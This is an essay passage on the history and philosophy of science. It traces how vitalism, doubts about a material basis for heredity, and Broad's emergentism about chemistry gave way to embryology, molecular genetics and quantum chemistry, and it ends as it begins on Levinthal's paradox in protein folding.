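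A molecular study of Driesch's own experiment took even longer, coming more than 130 years after he first shook embryos apart. Suzuki, Yaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling the regulative development and molecular mechanisms of identical sea urchin twins*, separated the cells again. Each half first grew into a flat sheet, which curled into a cup and closed into a sphere. Closing the sphere brought the front and rear ends of the embryo together, which collapsed its main axis. Six hours later the two ends were on opposite sides again, because the rear had stayed in place and a new front had formed elsewhere. When the researchers blocked Wnt/β-catenin signalling, the front did not move. Intact embryos use the same signalling system to set up this axis. The half-embryo therefore rebuilds its missing order with signals that it would have used anyway. Many of the details are still unknown.

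### Was vitalism refuted or abandoned?

Historians of chemistry, Ramberg among them, argue that no single experiment could have refuted vitalism, because the word meant different things to different people. Experiments did refute the claims that urea cannot form outside a living body and that sugar cannot ferment without living cells. Entelechy is harder to refute, because someone could accept everything biologists have learned about gradients and still insist that entelechy acts as well. Biologists abandoned it because they no longer needed it to explain anything.

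Some critics thought that vitalism had never explained anything. In 1907 the French philosopher Henri Bergson attributed the creativity of evolution to an *élan vital*, or vital impetus. According to *Vitalism and cognition in a conscious universe*, the biologist Julian Huxley replied that one might as well explain a railway engine by an *élan locomotif*. Mörner similarly complained that the phrase "life expression" provided a word instead of a deeper insight.

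Driesch answered that physicists also introduce something new and elementary when everything they already know fails to explain the facts, and that he had done no more than that. Newton, for example, did not say what gravity was. But Driesch gave no law for entelechy, whereas Newton's law gives the strength of the pull between any two masses at any distance, so measurements could have proved it wrong.

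Driesch used a physical cause to explain why some half-embryos become whole and others do not. If an experimenter separates the first two cells of a comb jelly, a sea animal that looks like a jellyfish, each grows into roughly half a larva. The idea of entelechy gives no reason to expect this. Driesch explained it by the structure of the egg's protoplasm, the living material around the nucleus. He and Morgan supported that explanation by cutting protoplasm from one side of a comb jelly egg while leaving the nucleus intact. The resulting larvae had the same defects.

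Vitalism's testable predictions were about what would never happen. Those about urea and fermentation were clear enough to test, and they failed. Entelechy led to no comparable predictions about which pieces of an embryo would survive as whole organisms, or what would happen if someone added a second source of Nodal.

Driesch was right that chemical composition alone cannot explain a body. The bones of the hand and the foot are made of the same material but have different shapes. He was also right that a cell's fate depends on its place in the whole embryo. But he wrongly assumed that ordinary interactions between the embryo's parts could not produce this dependence.

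## Heredity: the claim that no material particle could carry it

Charles Darwin wrote in *On the Origin of Species* (1859) that the laws governing inheritance were "quite unknown", meaning that nobody had found them yet. Nine years later he proposed a mechanism called pangenesis, in which every part of the body sheds minute particles, or gemmules, that collect in the reproductive organs and carry the parent's traits to the offspring. According to *Discovering, Integrating, and Reinterpreting the Molecular Logic of Life*, experiments soon cast doubt on this theory. Darwin's cousin Francis Galton transfused blood between rabbits with different coats and bred from them, but the young did not take on the donors' colours. Darwin replied that he had never said gemmules travel in the blood.

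Pangenesis was wrong, but it attributed heredity to particles that an experimenter could look for. The claim that no particles could carry heredity came half a century later, from biologists who knew far more about cells than Darwin did.

### Haldane and Bateson

John Scott Haldane had worked out much of how the body regulates breathing, and in 1906 the *British Medical Journal* ranked him among the foremost living physiologists, as Sturdy (2011) recounts in *The Meanings of 'Life'*. In *Mechanism, life and personality*, four lectures to students at Guy's Hospital in London, Haldane (1913) argued that a mechanical theory of heredity would need the nucleus of a fertilised egg to contain a mechanism that could build every organ in its right place. That mechanism would also have to divide through countless generations without losing any of its structure. Haldane thought this absurd and called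 the mechanistic theory of heredity "not merely unproven, it is impossible", in a passage quoted in The Spectator's *The Creed of a Physiologist* (1914).

This resembles Driesch's argument that no machine could survive being cut up, but Haldane did not believe in entelechy or any other vital force. He dismissed ordinary vitalism as an unproved hypothesis that covered up ignorance. Haldane thought the living organism was a basic, irreducible concept of biology, as matter is of physics, and that science should aim to explain the inorganic in terms of the organic.

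William Bateson, the biologist who named genetics, had a similar doubt. He championed the work of Gregor Mendel, who had found that parents pass on traits through separate "factors" that do not blend. In 1915 T. H. Morgan and three colleagues argued in a book that these factors, now called genes, lie at fixed places along the chromosomes, the threads in a cell's nucleus. Bateson reviewed the book in *Science* the next year and observed that the particles of chromatin, the material that makes up chromosomes, were "almost homogeneous under any known test". He wrote that supposing such particles could by their material nature confer all the properties of life "surpasses the range of even the most convinced materialism".

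Most of the review was less sweeping. Many of the objections Martins lists in *Teria William Bateson rejeitado a teoria cromossômica?* were requests for more data. Closely related species can have very different numbers of chromosomes. Nobody had seen chromosomes exchange segments under the microscope, as Morgan's theory required. Morgan's group had found no factor on the fruit fly's Y chromosome, although it is larger than the X. The historian William Coleman attributed Bateson's resistance to a philosophical dislike of materialism, but Martins finds no evidence for this and points out that Bateson had compared hereditary factors to atoms in 1901.

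Bateson had also come close to the right answer. In a 1914 address in Melbourne, reprinted on Queen's University's site *Bateson's Addresses*, he doubted that the factors were "in any simple or literal sense material particles" and suspected that their properties depended on "some phenomenon of arrangement". The site's editor suggests reading "arrangement" as sequence or code. That reading may be generous, because Bateson also liked to explain living form by vortices and waves. Still, he had thought of a way for similar material to have different effects.

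Calvin Bridges, one of Morgan's co-authors, soon supplied the data Bateson wanted. He studied crosses between white-eyed female flies and red-eyed males. The daughters normally have red eyes, because they get one X chromosome from each parent and the father's carries the factor for red. A few daughters had white eyes. Under the microscope, these had two X chromosomes and a Y, so they had received both Xs from their mother and none from their father. Martins thinks this evidence persuaded Bateson, who saw Bridges's slides in New York in December 1921. Rushton (2013), in *William Bateson and the chromosome theory of heredity*, also describes a reluctant acceptance that year. Bateson now agreed that chromosomes carry the factors, but no one could explain how chromatin carried them.

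### Physicists in search of a paradox

The physicist Niels Bohr gave a new reason for this doubt in a 1932 lecture, "Light and Life". He argued that measuring what each atom in an animal contributes to keeping it alive would kill the animal. He therefore proposed that biologists accept life as an irreducible fact, just as physicists had accepted the quantum of action, the smallest unit in which atoms exchange energy over time, without deriving it from anything else.

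The argument shows at most that nobody can follow every atom of one living animal. Biologists could instead break open millions of similar cells, study a different part in each experiment, and put the results together. Buchner had already ground yeast to a paste and learned from it how yeast ferments sugar.

Bohr's lecture drew Max Delbrück, a young physicist in the audience, into biology. Delbrück hoped that heredity would produce a paradox like that of the hydrogen atom, and that it would lead to a new kind of law. Under classical physics, the atom's electron should have spiralled into the nucleus almost at once, but atoms are stable, and this contradiction led Bohr to the first quantum theory of the atom.

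Schrödinger (1944), in *What is Life?*, tried to explain why the physics and chemistry of the day could not account for events inside an organism. The familiar laws of physics are reliable because they average over enormous numbers of atoms. If a small volume of gas contains n molecules on average, the actual number typically differs from n by about √n, so the relative error is

√n/n = 1/√n

For a million molecules, the statistical error is 0.1 per cent. Experiments with X-rays suggested that a mutation occurs in a region of only about a thousand atoms, for which the error would be about 3 per cent. Yet genes are very stable. Schrödinger's example was the Habsburgs' protruding lower lip, which the family passed on for centuries while the gene stayed at body temperature.

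He then removed much of the difficulty himself. Following Delbrück's earlier model, he proposed that a gene is a molecule whose chemical bonds hold its atoms in place so firmly that ordinary heat rarely dislodges them. He still expected living matter to involve "other laws of physics", which would become as much a part of physics as the known ones.

No one found such laws, but the search for them helped biology a great deal. Haldane had placed the limit at the organism as a whole, which left little to measure. Delbrück expected his paradox to appear only when someone had very exact data about the simplest thing that reproduces and found that no ordinary mechanism could explain the data. He therefore had to look for an ordinary mechanism as hard as anyone who believed there was one.

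Delbrück chose bacteriophages, or phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. About half an hour after one phage enters a bacterium, the cell bursts and releases a hundred or so new ones, which an experimenter can count by the clear spots they make in a layer of bacteria. Delbrück and Salvador Luria gathered a group of researchers who worked on the same few phages and could compare results. Alfred Hershey belonged to this group, and James Watson was Luria's student. Schrödinger's book helped to interest Watson, Francis Crick and Maurice Wilkins in the gene. Bohr withdrew his suggestion in 1962, when he said he saw no reason to expect an inherent limit to explaining life by physics and chemistry. Delbrück, still hoping to find a paradox, moved on to a fungus that bends towards light.

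### Finding the substance

As early as 1895, the cell biologist E. B. Wilson suggested that inheritance might consist in passing on "a particular chemical compound" (quoted in *The Transformation Experiment of Frederick Griffith I*). Chromosomes contain both protein and DNA, and for decades most biologists favoured protein as the carrier of heredity. Protein has about twenty kinds of building block, the amino acids, whereas DNA has four, which differ only in a part called the base: adenine (A), thymine (T), guanine (G) or cytosine (C). The chemist Phoebus Levene had proposed that these four repeat in equal amounts along the molecule. DNA therefore seemed too uniform to carry heredity, a more exact version of Bateson's objection to chromatin.

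Frederick Griffith found the first clue in 1928. Pneumonia bacteria with a smooth outer capsule kill mice, while a rough strain without a capsule does not. Griffith injected mice with live rough bacteria and heat-killed smooth ones. The mice died, and he recovered live smooth bacteria from their blood. Something from the dead cells had given the live ones a capsule, and their descendants inherited it.

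Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty spent years purifying this substance and published the result in 1944. They extracted material from heat-killed smooth bacteria, removed as much protein and capsule sugar as they could, and tested what remained on rough bacteria in a test tube. It transformed them even at a dilution of one part in 600 million. Preparations that break down DNA stopped it from working, but enzymes that digest protein or RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, did not. The ratio of nitrogen to phosphorus in the purified material also matched that of DNA.

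This was strong evidence, but the biochemist Alfred Mirsky objected that even the purest samples might contain one or two per cent protein. At such dilutions, it was hard to rule out a trace of protein as the cause.

Hershey and Martha Chase approached the question differently in 1952. A phage is little more than DNA in a protein coat. Protein contains sulphur but almost no phosphorus, and DNA contains phosphorus but no sulphur. Hershey and Chase grew one batch of phages with radioactive sulphur and another with radioactive phosphorus, and let each infect bacteria. They then shook the bacteria in a kitchen blender to tear off anything stuck to the outside, and spun the mixture so that the cells sank. The blender removed 75 to 80 per cent of the sulphur but only 21 to 35 per cent of the phosphorus, and the infected cells still produced new phages. The new phages contained 30 per cent or more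 of the original phosphorus and less than 1 per cent of the sulphur.

This experiment separated protein from DNA less cleanly than Avery's had, since up to a quarter of the labelled protein stayed with the cells, but it convinced more people. It agreed with his result using an independent method in an unrelated organism, and the same contaminant was unlikely to have misled both teams. By then Erwin Chargaff had also shown that the proportions of the four bases vary between species, so the bases could not repeat in the regular pattern Levene had proposed.

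### A molecule that can divide and stay whole

In 1953 Watson and Crick worked out the structure of DNA with the help of X-ray photographs and measurements by Rosalind Franklin, Raymond Gosling and Wilkins. Two strands wind around each other, and the bases on one strand pair with those on the other, always A with T and G with C. This explained a second observation of Chargaff's, that DNA contains as much A as T and as much G as C. If one strand reads ATGCC, the bases opposite are TACGG. Should the strands separate, each determines what its new partner must be:

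ATGCC → ATGCC paired with TACGG

TACGG → TACGG paired with ATGCC

Haldane believed that no mechanism could divide repeatedly without losing its structure. DNA can, because each of its two strands is enough to restore the whole molecule.

The mathematician John von Neumann had already dealt with the logical side of the problem in 1948, when he showed how a machine could copy itself without needing a description of itself that includes a description of that description, and so on forever. The biologist Sydney Brenner explains the solution in an interview for Web of Stories. One component builds whatever machine an instruction tape describes, another copies the tape without acting on it, and a third controls when each of them works. The tape has to describe only these three components, because the new machine gets its tape by copying. Brenner adds that Schrödinger was wrong to suppose that the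 chromosomes contain both the plan and the means of carrying it out. In a cell, DNA is the tape, and mostly proteins and RNA do the building and copying.

The double helix suggested how DNA might be copied, but there were other possibilities. The original helix might stay intact while the cell made an entirely new one, or the old material might end up scattered in fragments through both copies. In 1958 Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl found a way to tell these apart by weight. They grew bacteria for many generations on food with a heavy form of nitrogen, so that all their DNA was heavy, and then switched them to ordinary nitrogen. At intervals they took out some DNA and spun it for about twenty hours in a solution of caesium chloride. The spinning makes the solution denser towards the bottom, and DNA gathers in a band where the density matches its own. Heavy DNA settles at about 1.724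 grams per cubic centimetre, and light DNA at about 1.710. The three hypotheses predict these bands:

| Generations after the switch | Each old strand gets a new partner | The old helix stays intact | Old material is scattered evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all at 1.724 | all at 1.724 | all at 1.724 |
| 1 | all at 1.717 | half at 1.724, half at 1.710 | all at 1.717 |
| 2 | half at 1.717, half at 1.710 | a quarter at 1.724, three quarters at 1.710 | all at about 1.714 |

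After one generation, Meselson and Stahl saw a single band halfway between heavy and light, which ruled out copying that leaves the original helix intact. After two generations, they saw two bands of about equal strength, one halfway and one light, which ruled out copying that scatters the old material evenly among the new molecules. After n generations, each original molecule has become 2ⁿ molecules, exactly two of which contain an old strand, so the half-heavy share is 2/2ⁿ, or a quarter after three generations.

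### Reading the sequence

Knowing that cells copy a sequence of bases does not explain what the sequence does. By the late 1950s biologists suspected that it specifies the order of amino acids in proteins, and they could work out the minimum length of a code word by counting. With the four bases as letters, there are 4 words of one letter, 4² = 16 of two letters and 4³ = 64 of three. Sixteen words are too few for twenty amino acids, so if all the words are the same length, they need at least three letters.

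Crick, Brenner and two colleagues tested this in 1961 on a phage gene, using chemicals that insert or remove single bases. One insertion ruined the gene because the cell reads bases in groups from a fixed starting point, and the extra base shifted every later group. Two insertions also ruined it. With three close together, the gene often worked again, as expected if each group has three bases.

In the same year Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei deciphered the first word. Like Buchner, they used juice from broken cells, in this case from ground-up bacteria, and the juice could still assemble proteins. A cell first copies a gene into RNA, which has the base uracil (U) in place of thymine, and builds the protein from this copy. Nirenberg and Matthaei added artificial RNA that consisted entirely of U. They made each of the twenty amino acids radioactive in turn, and only phenylalanine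 formed a radioactive protein, so UUU means phenylalanine. By 1966 several laboratories had worked out all 64 words. Sixty-one stand for amino acids, and the other three mark the end of a protein.

Bateson's difficulty now has an exact answer. A stretch of DNA only ten letters long can have

4¹⁰ = 1,048,576

different sequences. Suppose that a chemist can measure only how much of each base a sample contains, and that a ten-letter strand has three As, three Ts, two Gs and two Cs. The number of sequences with exactly that composition is

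10!/(3! × 3! × 2! × 2!) = 25,200

All of these would look the same in the test, although they could have quite different effects in a cell. Bateson was right that chromatin looked almost uniform under every test he knew. But none of those tests could detect the order of the bases, so their results gave no reason to think chromatin lacked variety. He could have avoided this mistake by taking his own remark about arrangement more seriously.

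Schrödinger had made much the same calculation before anyone knew the structure of DNA. He observed that Morse code makes thirty different signs from dots and dashes in groups of up to four, and that three symbols in groups of up to ten would make 88,572. He called the gene an "aperiodic crystal", a solid whose units are firmly bonded but do not simply repeat. In *What is Life?*, he expected new physical laws but also gave a good sketch of why heredity would not need them.

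### From genome to organism

Haldane had asked for both a mechanism that copies itself and a mechanism that builds an animal. The experiments from Avery to Nirenberg explained the copying and how cells make proteins. Geneticists made progress partly by setting aside the question of how an animal develops. Morgan and his colleagues admitted in 1915 that Mendel's laws do not explain development. Bateson had recommended studying how differences pass from parent to offspring before trying to explain how an egg becomes a chicken, because breaking up the problem this way would give researchers "fresh chances".

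He also kept asking an unanswered question that he had raised as early as 1904. If chromosomes determine what a body is like, why do they look the same in every tissue? Much of the answer is that cells with the same DNA use different parts of it. François Jacob and Jacques Monod showed in 1961 how a bacterium makes the enzymes for digesting milk sugar only when that sugar is present. A protein binds to the DNA and blocks the genes for these enzymes until a product of the sugar makes it detach. Animal cells switch genes on and off using far more elaborate combinations of such signals, including the chemical gradients that pattern an embryo.

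Knowing how heredity works in principle does not let anyone work out a body from its DNA sequence. Even human height, which is easy to measure and strongly inherited, depends on thousands of places in the genome. In 2022, Loïc Yengo and colleagues compared 5.4 million people and found 12,111 variants associated with height, which together accounted for about 40 per cent of the variation in height among people of European ancestry. Nobody knows what many of these variants do in a growing child.

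The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a simpler case. Biologists have traced every cell division that leads from its egg to the 959 body cells of the adult, and since 1998 they have had nearly all of its genome sequence, about 100 million DNA letters. They still cannot work out from the sequence alone how the worm will develop. They have to watch it grow, disable genes one at a time and see what changes.

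## The chemical bond

Vitalists thought that physics and chemistry could explain nonliving matter but not life. The English philosophers John Stuart Mill and C. D. Broad suspected that even ordinary chemistry was irreducible to physics, because nobody could work out the properties of a simple compound like water from those of its elements.

### Mill on water

In *Of the Composition of Causes*, a chapter of his *System of Logic* (1843), Mill contrasted chemistry with mechanics. If one force pushes a body north while another pushes it east, the body ends up where it would have been if the forces had acted one after the other, so anyone who knows what each force does alone can calculate what they do together. Mill thought chemistry was different. Water shows no trace of the properties of hydrogen or oxygen, and sugar of lead does not taste like lead and acetic acid combined. He called the new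 laws that arise when elements combine *heteropathic*, and thought it impossible to deduce all of chemistry from the laws of the separate elements.

But Mill was quite hopeful about prediction. He wrote that a compound's effects would never be the sum of its elements' effects, but that some constant relation might still connect the two, and chemists who found it could predict the result of a new combination before trying it. He credited this goal to Comte, who seems to have been more optimistic about chemistry on Earth than about the chemistry of the stars. Mill was right that the effects do not simply add up, and the later explanation of the bond does not treat them as a sum.

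### Broad's archangel

Broad's *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925) made the argument more precise. To explain a whole by its parts, we need to know how the parts behave separately and what law combines their behaviours. This is true even of two taps filling a tank, since each may deliver less water when both are open. Someone who has never seen a clock can predict how one will run, because the laws for springs and wheels come from studying other things. Chemists had no such general law. As far as anyone knew, a chemist who had studied silver, chlorine and all their other compounds would still have to study silver chloride itself to learn its properties.

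Broad called a property of a whole *emergent* if nobody could deduce it, even in theory, from complete knowledge of the parts on their own and in other combinations. To set practical difficulties aside, he imagined a "mathematical archangel" who could do any calculation and see atoms as easily as we see haystacks. If the properties of silver chloride are emergent, even the archangel could not predict them. Broad's claim did not depend on the mathematical difficulties, which he called "trivial" for his purpose.

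He thought chemistry was the most plausible example of emergence, but he conceded that apparent emergence in the physical world might always be due to our ignorance of microscopic structure or our poor mathematics.

Broad was certain that even the archangel could not deduce a smell from physics. If chemistry does follow from physics, the archangel could work out that nitrogen and hydrogen form ammonia, with three hydrogen atoms for each nitrogen atom, and that it dissolves easily in water. He could even predict its effects on the lining of the nose and the nerves behind it. But he could not know what ammonia smells like, or that it smells of anything, unless he had smelled it or someone had told him. This second claim is about conscious experience, so an explanation of how atoms bond has no bearing on it.

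### Why two hydrogen atoms stick together

Some bonds were easy to understand in 1925. In table salt, sodium gives an electron to chlorine, and the opposite charges attract. The bond between two hydrogen atoms was harder to explain, because both atoms are neutral and neither gives its electron to the other. The American chemist G. N. Lewis had proposed in 1916 that such atoms share a pair of electrons. *The Genesis of the Quantum Theory of the Chemical Bond* (Esposito and Naddeo, 2013) notes that his theory did not explain what forces were involved. Walter Heitler and Fritz London explained them in 1927, two years after Broad's book.

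A hydrogen atom consists of a nucleus and one electron. Quantum mechanics describes the electron with a *wave function*, which has a value at every point in space. The square of that value gives the probability of finding the electron near that point. The wave function is largest at the nucleus and decreases exponentially with distance from it.

Let a be the wave function of an electron around nucleus A, and b that of an electron around nucleus B. With electron 1 at A and electron 2 at B, the wave function of the pair is a(1)b(2). But electrons are identical, so a(2)b(1), with the two swapped, is just as good a description. Quantum mechanics allows two ways of combining them that treat the electrons alike:

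Ψ₊ = a(1)b(2) + a(2)b(1)

Ψ₋ = a(1)b(2) − a(2)b(1)

Heitler and London worked out the energy of each combination, compared with two hydrogen atoms far apart:

E₊ = (C + X)/(1 + S)

E₋ = (C − X)/(1 − S)

C is the ordinary electrical energy between the two atoms if each electron stays with its own nucleus. S measures how much the two wave functions overlap. X is the *exchange term*, which appears only because the swapped arrangement is part of the description, and classical physics has nothing like it. If the nuclei are 0.87 ångströms apart (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), C is −0.45 eV, X is −4.19 eV and S is 0.47. Then

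E₊ = (−0.45 − 4.19)/1.47 ≈ −3.2 eV

E₋ = (−0.45 + 4.19)/0.53 ≈ +7.1 eV

In the first state the atoms have less energy together than apart, so they stay together until something supplies the 3.2 eV needed to separate them. In the second state they repel each other. At this distance, C alone would give only about a seventh of the binding energy.

The only forces in the calculation are electrical, and "exchange" is not an additional one. The energy falls because sharing electrons lowers their kinetic energy, which in quantum mechanics depends on how steeply the wave function changes from place to place. When two atoms share their electrons, the wave function no longer has to fade on the side facing the other atom, so it is flatter between the nuclei. In Heitler and London's state at 0.87 ångströms, this lowers the kinetic energy by about 4.4 eV, while the electrical energy rises by about 1.3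 eV. Ψ₋ changes sign when the electrons swap places, so it has to pass through zero, which makes it steeper and raises the energy.

Many textbooks instead attribute the bond to electrons gathering between the nuclei and pulling them together. Halfway between the nuclei, the electron density is indeed 15 per cent higher for Ψ₊ than for two unaltered atoms, and 41 per cent lower for Ψ₋. But Klaus Ruedenberg argued in 1962 that this gathering does not by itself account for the bond. In the real molecule, the electron clouds also shrink towards the nuclei, which lowers the electrical energy and raises the kinetic energy again. The final totals therefore make the textbook account look better than it is.

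Heitler and London also considered helium. Every electron has a spin, which can point in one of two directions, and the Pauli exclusion principle allows Ψ₊ only if the two spins are opposite. Two hydrogen atoms can meet this condition. A helium atom already has two electrons with opposite spins, so the principle leaves only the repelling kind of state for a pair of helium atoms. The theory therefore predicts that hydrogen forms molecules and helium does not. London extended the idea to valence, the number of bonds an atom can form. For example, he concluded that sulphur can have a valence of 2, 4 or 6, whereas oxygen, when it forms bonds, can only have a valence of 2.

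This meets Broad's test. Broad let the archangel use any knowledge gained from other combinations of the parts, and physicists had learned Schrödinger's equation and the exclusion principle by studying atoms, not hydrogen molecules.

### Getting the numbers right

Heitler and London only estimated the exchange term. Yoshikatsu Sugiura calculated it properly a few months later, and other young physicists then tried to close the gap with experiment. Park (2009), in *Between Accuracy and Manageability*, compares their results:

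| Calculation | Binding energy (eV) | Distance between nuclei (ångströms) |
|---|---|---|
| Heitler and London, 1927 (rough estimate) | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Sugiura, 1927 | 3.14 | 0.87 |
| Wang, 1928 | 3.76 | 0.73 |
| Rosen, 1931 | 4.02 | 0.74 |
| James and Coolidge, 1933 | 4.70 | 0.74 |
| Experiment | 4.73 | 0.74 |

Shou Chin Wang let the electron clouds shrink, and Nathan Rosen also let them bulge towards each other. Hubert James and Albert Coolidge replaced the two-atom picture with a general wave function that had adjustable coefficients and included terms that depend on the distance between the two electrons. Any choice of coefficients gives an energy at or above the true one, so they could keep adjusting them to lower the energy without going below the true value. One term gave a binding energy of 2.56 eV, five gave 4.51 and thirteen gave 4.70. They used only the equation and constants such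 as the charge and mass of the electron, with no measurements of hydrogen gas.

A good match with experiment can also be luck. Physicists had calculated good binding energies for the lithium molecule by ignoring each atom's inner electrons. When James included them, the agreement disappeared, because several errors had been cancelling out. Chemists called this "the nightmare of inner shells". James had a method that could in principle treat any two-atom molecule to any precision, but he thought "the limits of human patience" would restrict its use.

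### Dirac's remark

In 1929 the physicist Paul Dirac wrote that the laws behind "the whole of chemistry" were completely known, and that the only difficulty was that applying them exactly leads to "equations much too complicated to be soluble". This is a claim from computation. His next sentence, which is less famous, called for approximate methods that would explain complex atomic systems without too much calculation, as Jones (2014) points out in *Density Functional Theory*. Dirac was right about the equations but slightly too confident about the laws, because he thought chemists could ignore relativity. Relativistic effects turned out to be the reason gold is yellow.

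Each electron has three coordinates, so the wave function of N electrons depends on 3N of them. Suppose that we store its value at ten points along each coordinate, which is a crude grid. The hydrogen molecule needs

10^(3 × 2) = 10⁶ numbers

Ammonia, Broad's example, has ten electrons and needs

10^(3 × 10) = 10³⁰ numbers

A computer that wrote down a billion numbers a second would take about 30 trillion years to finish. One silver atom and one chlorine atom have 64 electrons between them and would need 10¹⁹² numbers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Broad could ignore this limit because he was asking what an archangel with unlimited mathematical skill could deduce.

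In his Nobel lecture, *Electronic structure of matter* (1999), Walter Kohn called the problem an "exponential wall". He suggested that the wave function of more than about a thousand electrons is not "a legitimate scientific concept", because nobody could calculate it accurately or record it if they did.

### Working without the full wave function

Chemists usually want to know a molecule's energy, its shape and how it reacts, and they can often get these without the 10³⁰ numbers of the full wave function. One method, developed by Douglas Hartree and others from 1928, treats each electron as if it moved in the average field of all the others. Ammonia then needs ten functions of three coordinates each, or 10 × 10³ = 10,000 numbers on the same grid. The method ignores how each electron's motion depends on where the others are at that moment. For the hydrogen molecule it gives a binding energy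 of 3.63 eV, about three quarters of the measured value, and chemists can add corrections.

Kohn and Pierre Hohenberg found a more radical simplification in 1964. They proved that the lowest energy of a set of electrons depends only on their density n(r), which is how many electrons there are, on average, per unit of volume at each point r. The density has three coordinates however many electrons there are, so it takes 1,000 numbers on the same grid for ammonia and for silver chloride alike. The energy is

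E[n] = F[n] + ∫ V(r) n(r) dr

V describes the pull of the nuclei, which differs from molecule to molecule. F describes the electrons' motion and repulsion of one another, and is the same for every molecule. The true density is the one that makes E smallest.

However, nobody has a practical formula for the exact F. In 1965 Kohn and Lu Sham separated out the parts they could calculate well and estimated the rest by treating each small region of the molecule as part of a uniform gas of electrons. The resulting method is *density functional theory*. Its success was not guaranteed. The physicists Llewellyn Thomas and Enrico Fermi had also used the density in the 1920s, but Edward Teller showed in 1962 that neutral atoms would never form a molecule under their theory.

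Kohn reported that computing time with density functional theory grows roughly as the square or cube of the number of atoms. Doubling the size of a molecule therefore makes the calculation four to eight times as long, whereas adding one electron to the full wave function makes the table a thousand times as long. In 1999 the theory could be used for hundreds of atoms, while accurate wave-function methods were hard to use beyond about ten. Jones notes that only 77 publications on the subject appeared in 1985, and that chemists took it up widely only after 1990. Some attractions between molecules and some materials with strongly interacting electrons have been difficult to model with the theory, and good results with one substance do not guarantee good results with another.

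### A proof that the general problem is hard

Schuch and Verstraete (2007), in *Computational Complexity of interacting electrons and fundamental limitations of Density Functional Theory*, gave strong reasons to think that nobody will find a formula for F that is both exact and quick to use. They considered electrons on a square grid, with a magnetic field that can be set separately at each site. The right choice of fields makes the electrons' lowest energy encode the answer to any problem in a class called QMA. These are problems for which a quantum computer could quickly check a proposed solution, though finding one may take far longer. A quick way to calculate F accurately would let an ordinary computer solve all of them quickly, which computer scientists believe is impossible.

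This proved limit rests on that belief about QMA. It also assumes a required accuracy that becomes stricter as the number of electrons grows, and fields tuned site by site, which ordinary molecules do not have. *Electronic Structure in a Fixed Basis is QMA-complete* (2021) extended the hardness result to a different version of the problem, but built the hard cases into the set of functions used to describe the electrons.

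The theorem rules out a quick method that works for every arrangement of electrons and fields. It doesn't settle whether a quick method exists for a particular molecule such as ammonia. This difference between the hardest cases and particular ones also matters for predicting how proteins fold. Schuch and Verstraete themselves call density functional theory "highly successful", because chemists can usually manage with less accuracy than the theorem assumes. *Quantum Chemistry in the Age of Quantum Computing* (2018) adds that the equations for real molecules are more restricted than those in the general hardness proofs.

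Typical molecules may be much easier to solve than the worst cases. *Is there evidence for exponential quantum advantage in quantum chemistry?* (2022) examined whether quantum computers will find the lowest energies of typical molecules exponentially faster than ordinary computers. They can do so only if these molecules are exponentially hard for even the best approximate methods on ordinary computers. The study found no evidence yet of such an advantage across chemistry as a whole.

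### Does chemistry follow from physics?

The philosopher Brian McLaughlin argued in 1992 that Mill and Broad belonged to a coherent tradition, which he called British emergentism. He attributed its decline to scientific discoveries rather than philosophical objections. On his account, Broad's view of chemistry was reasonable in 1925 but lost its best evidence when quantum mechanics explained the chemical bond.

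Robin Hendry, a philosopher of chemistry, thinks this concedes too much to physics. His argument concerns the structure of molecules. Acetone and propionaldehyde, two compounds that Broad mentions, each have three carbon atoms, six hydrogens and one oxygen, but in different arrangements. The complete quantum-mechanical equation includes only the particles and the forces between them, so it is the same for both compounds. Its lowest-energy solution for an isolated molecule looks the same from every direction and so has no shape. In practice chemists follow Max Born and Robert Oppenheimer, who treated the heavy nuclei as fixed and solved the equation for the electrons alone. Hendry objects that this assumes the structure instead of deriving it.

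One reply is that chemists do not need to know the structure beforehand. They can calculate the energy for many arrangements of the nuclei and look for those where any small change would raise the energy. Acetone and propionaldehyde are two such arrangements, and a chemist could find both without having seen a sample of either. This is enough to answer Broad, who asked only whether someone could deduce a compound's properties without studying it.

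It doesn't explain why a real molecule has one structure rather than a quantum combination of both, like the combination of two electron arrangements in Heitler and London's state. Alexander Franklin and Vanessa Seifert reply that this is the *measurement problem*, the general question of why we find definite outcomes when quantum mechanics describes combinations of them. The same question arises for a pointer on a dial, so it is a difficulty within physics and does not show that chemistry has laws of its own.

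Historians of quantum chemistry often mean something else by reduction. Park describes their view that the early optimism faded in the 1930s, and that chemists accepted quantum mechanics but kept their own methods and language. Broad had already noticed that chemists who believed in the electron theory could "make scarcely any use of it" in their research. They relied on rules, such as that a compound is usually acidic if it has a carbon atom bonded to both an oxygen atom and an OH group. Chemists still use that rule because it is much faster than solving an equation, but its usefulness isn't evidence that it couldn't be derived from one.

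## Protein folding

Quantum chemists struggle to calculate the behaviour of small molecules, and a protein can contain thousands of atoms. Its chain of amino acids folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein can do. Many accounts of folding begin with *Levinthal's paradox*: a protein has so many possible shapes that finding the right one should take longer than the age of the universe, yet most proteins fold within seconds. The molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal used the huge number of shapes to argue that folding is not a random search, and he suggested what guides it. Accounts that leave this out can suggest that he thought folding was inexplicable.

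### Levinthal's argument

Levinthal (1969), in *How to Fold Graciously*, considered a protein of 150 amino acids. (The published text is a listener's notes on his talk.) He counted 300 rotations along the chain and put the number of possible shapes at 10³⁰⁰, or ten settings for each rotation. A protein that folds in a few seconds can try at most about 10⁸ of them. Levinthal concluded that folding is "speeded and guided by the rapid formation of local interactions", meaning that short stretches of the chain settle first and determine how the rest folds.

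People who mention the paradox often cite Levinthal's earlier summary instead, *Are There Pathways for Protein Folding?* (1968), which does not contain it. Both texts describe experiments on an enzyme from the bacterium *E. coli*. Some mutants produced working enzyme only if they grew below 37 °C, but the enzyme, once formed, survived heating to 90 °C. Warmth therefore stopped the enzyme from forming without making the finished enzyme unstable, which would be odd if only the final state mattered. Levinthal admitted that the slow step was the joining of two chains, so the experiments are better evidence about how chains assemble than about how a single chain folds.

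The usual textbook numbers are smaller than his. Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi (1992), in *Levinthal's paradox*, allow three states for each of the 100 links in a chain of 101 *residues*, as biochemists call the amino acids in a chain. If the protein tries 10¹³ shapes a second, or about 3 × 10²⁰ a year, trying them all takes

3¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5 × 10⁴⁷ shapes

(5 × 10⁴⁷)/(3 × 10²⁰) ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁷ years

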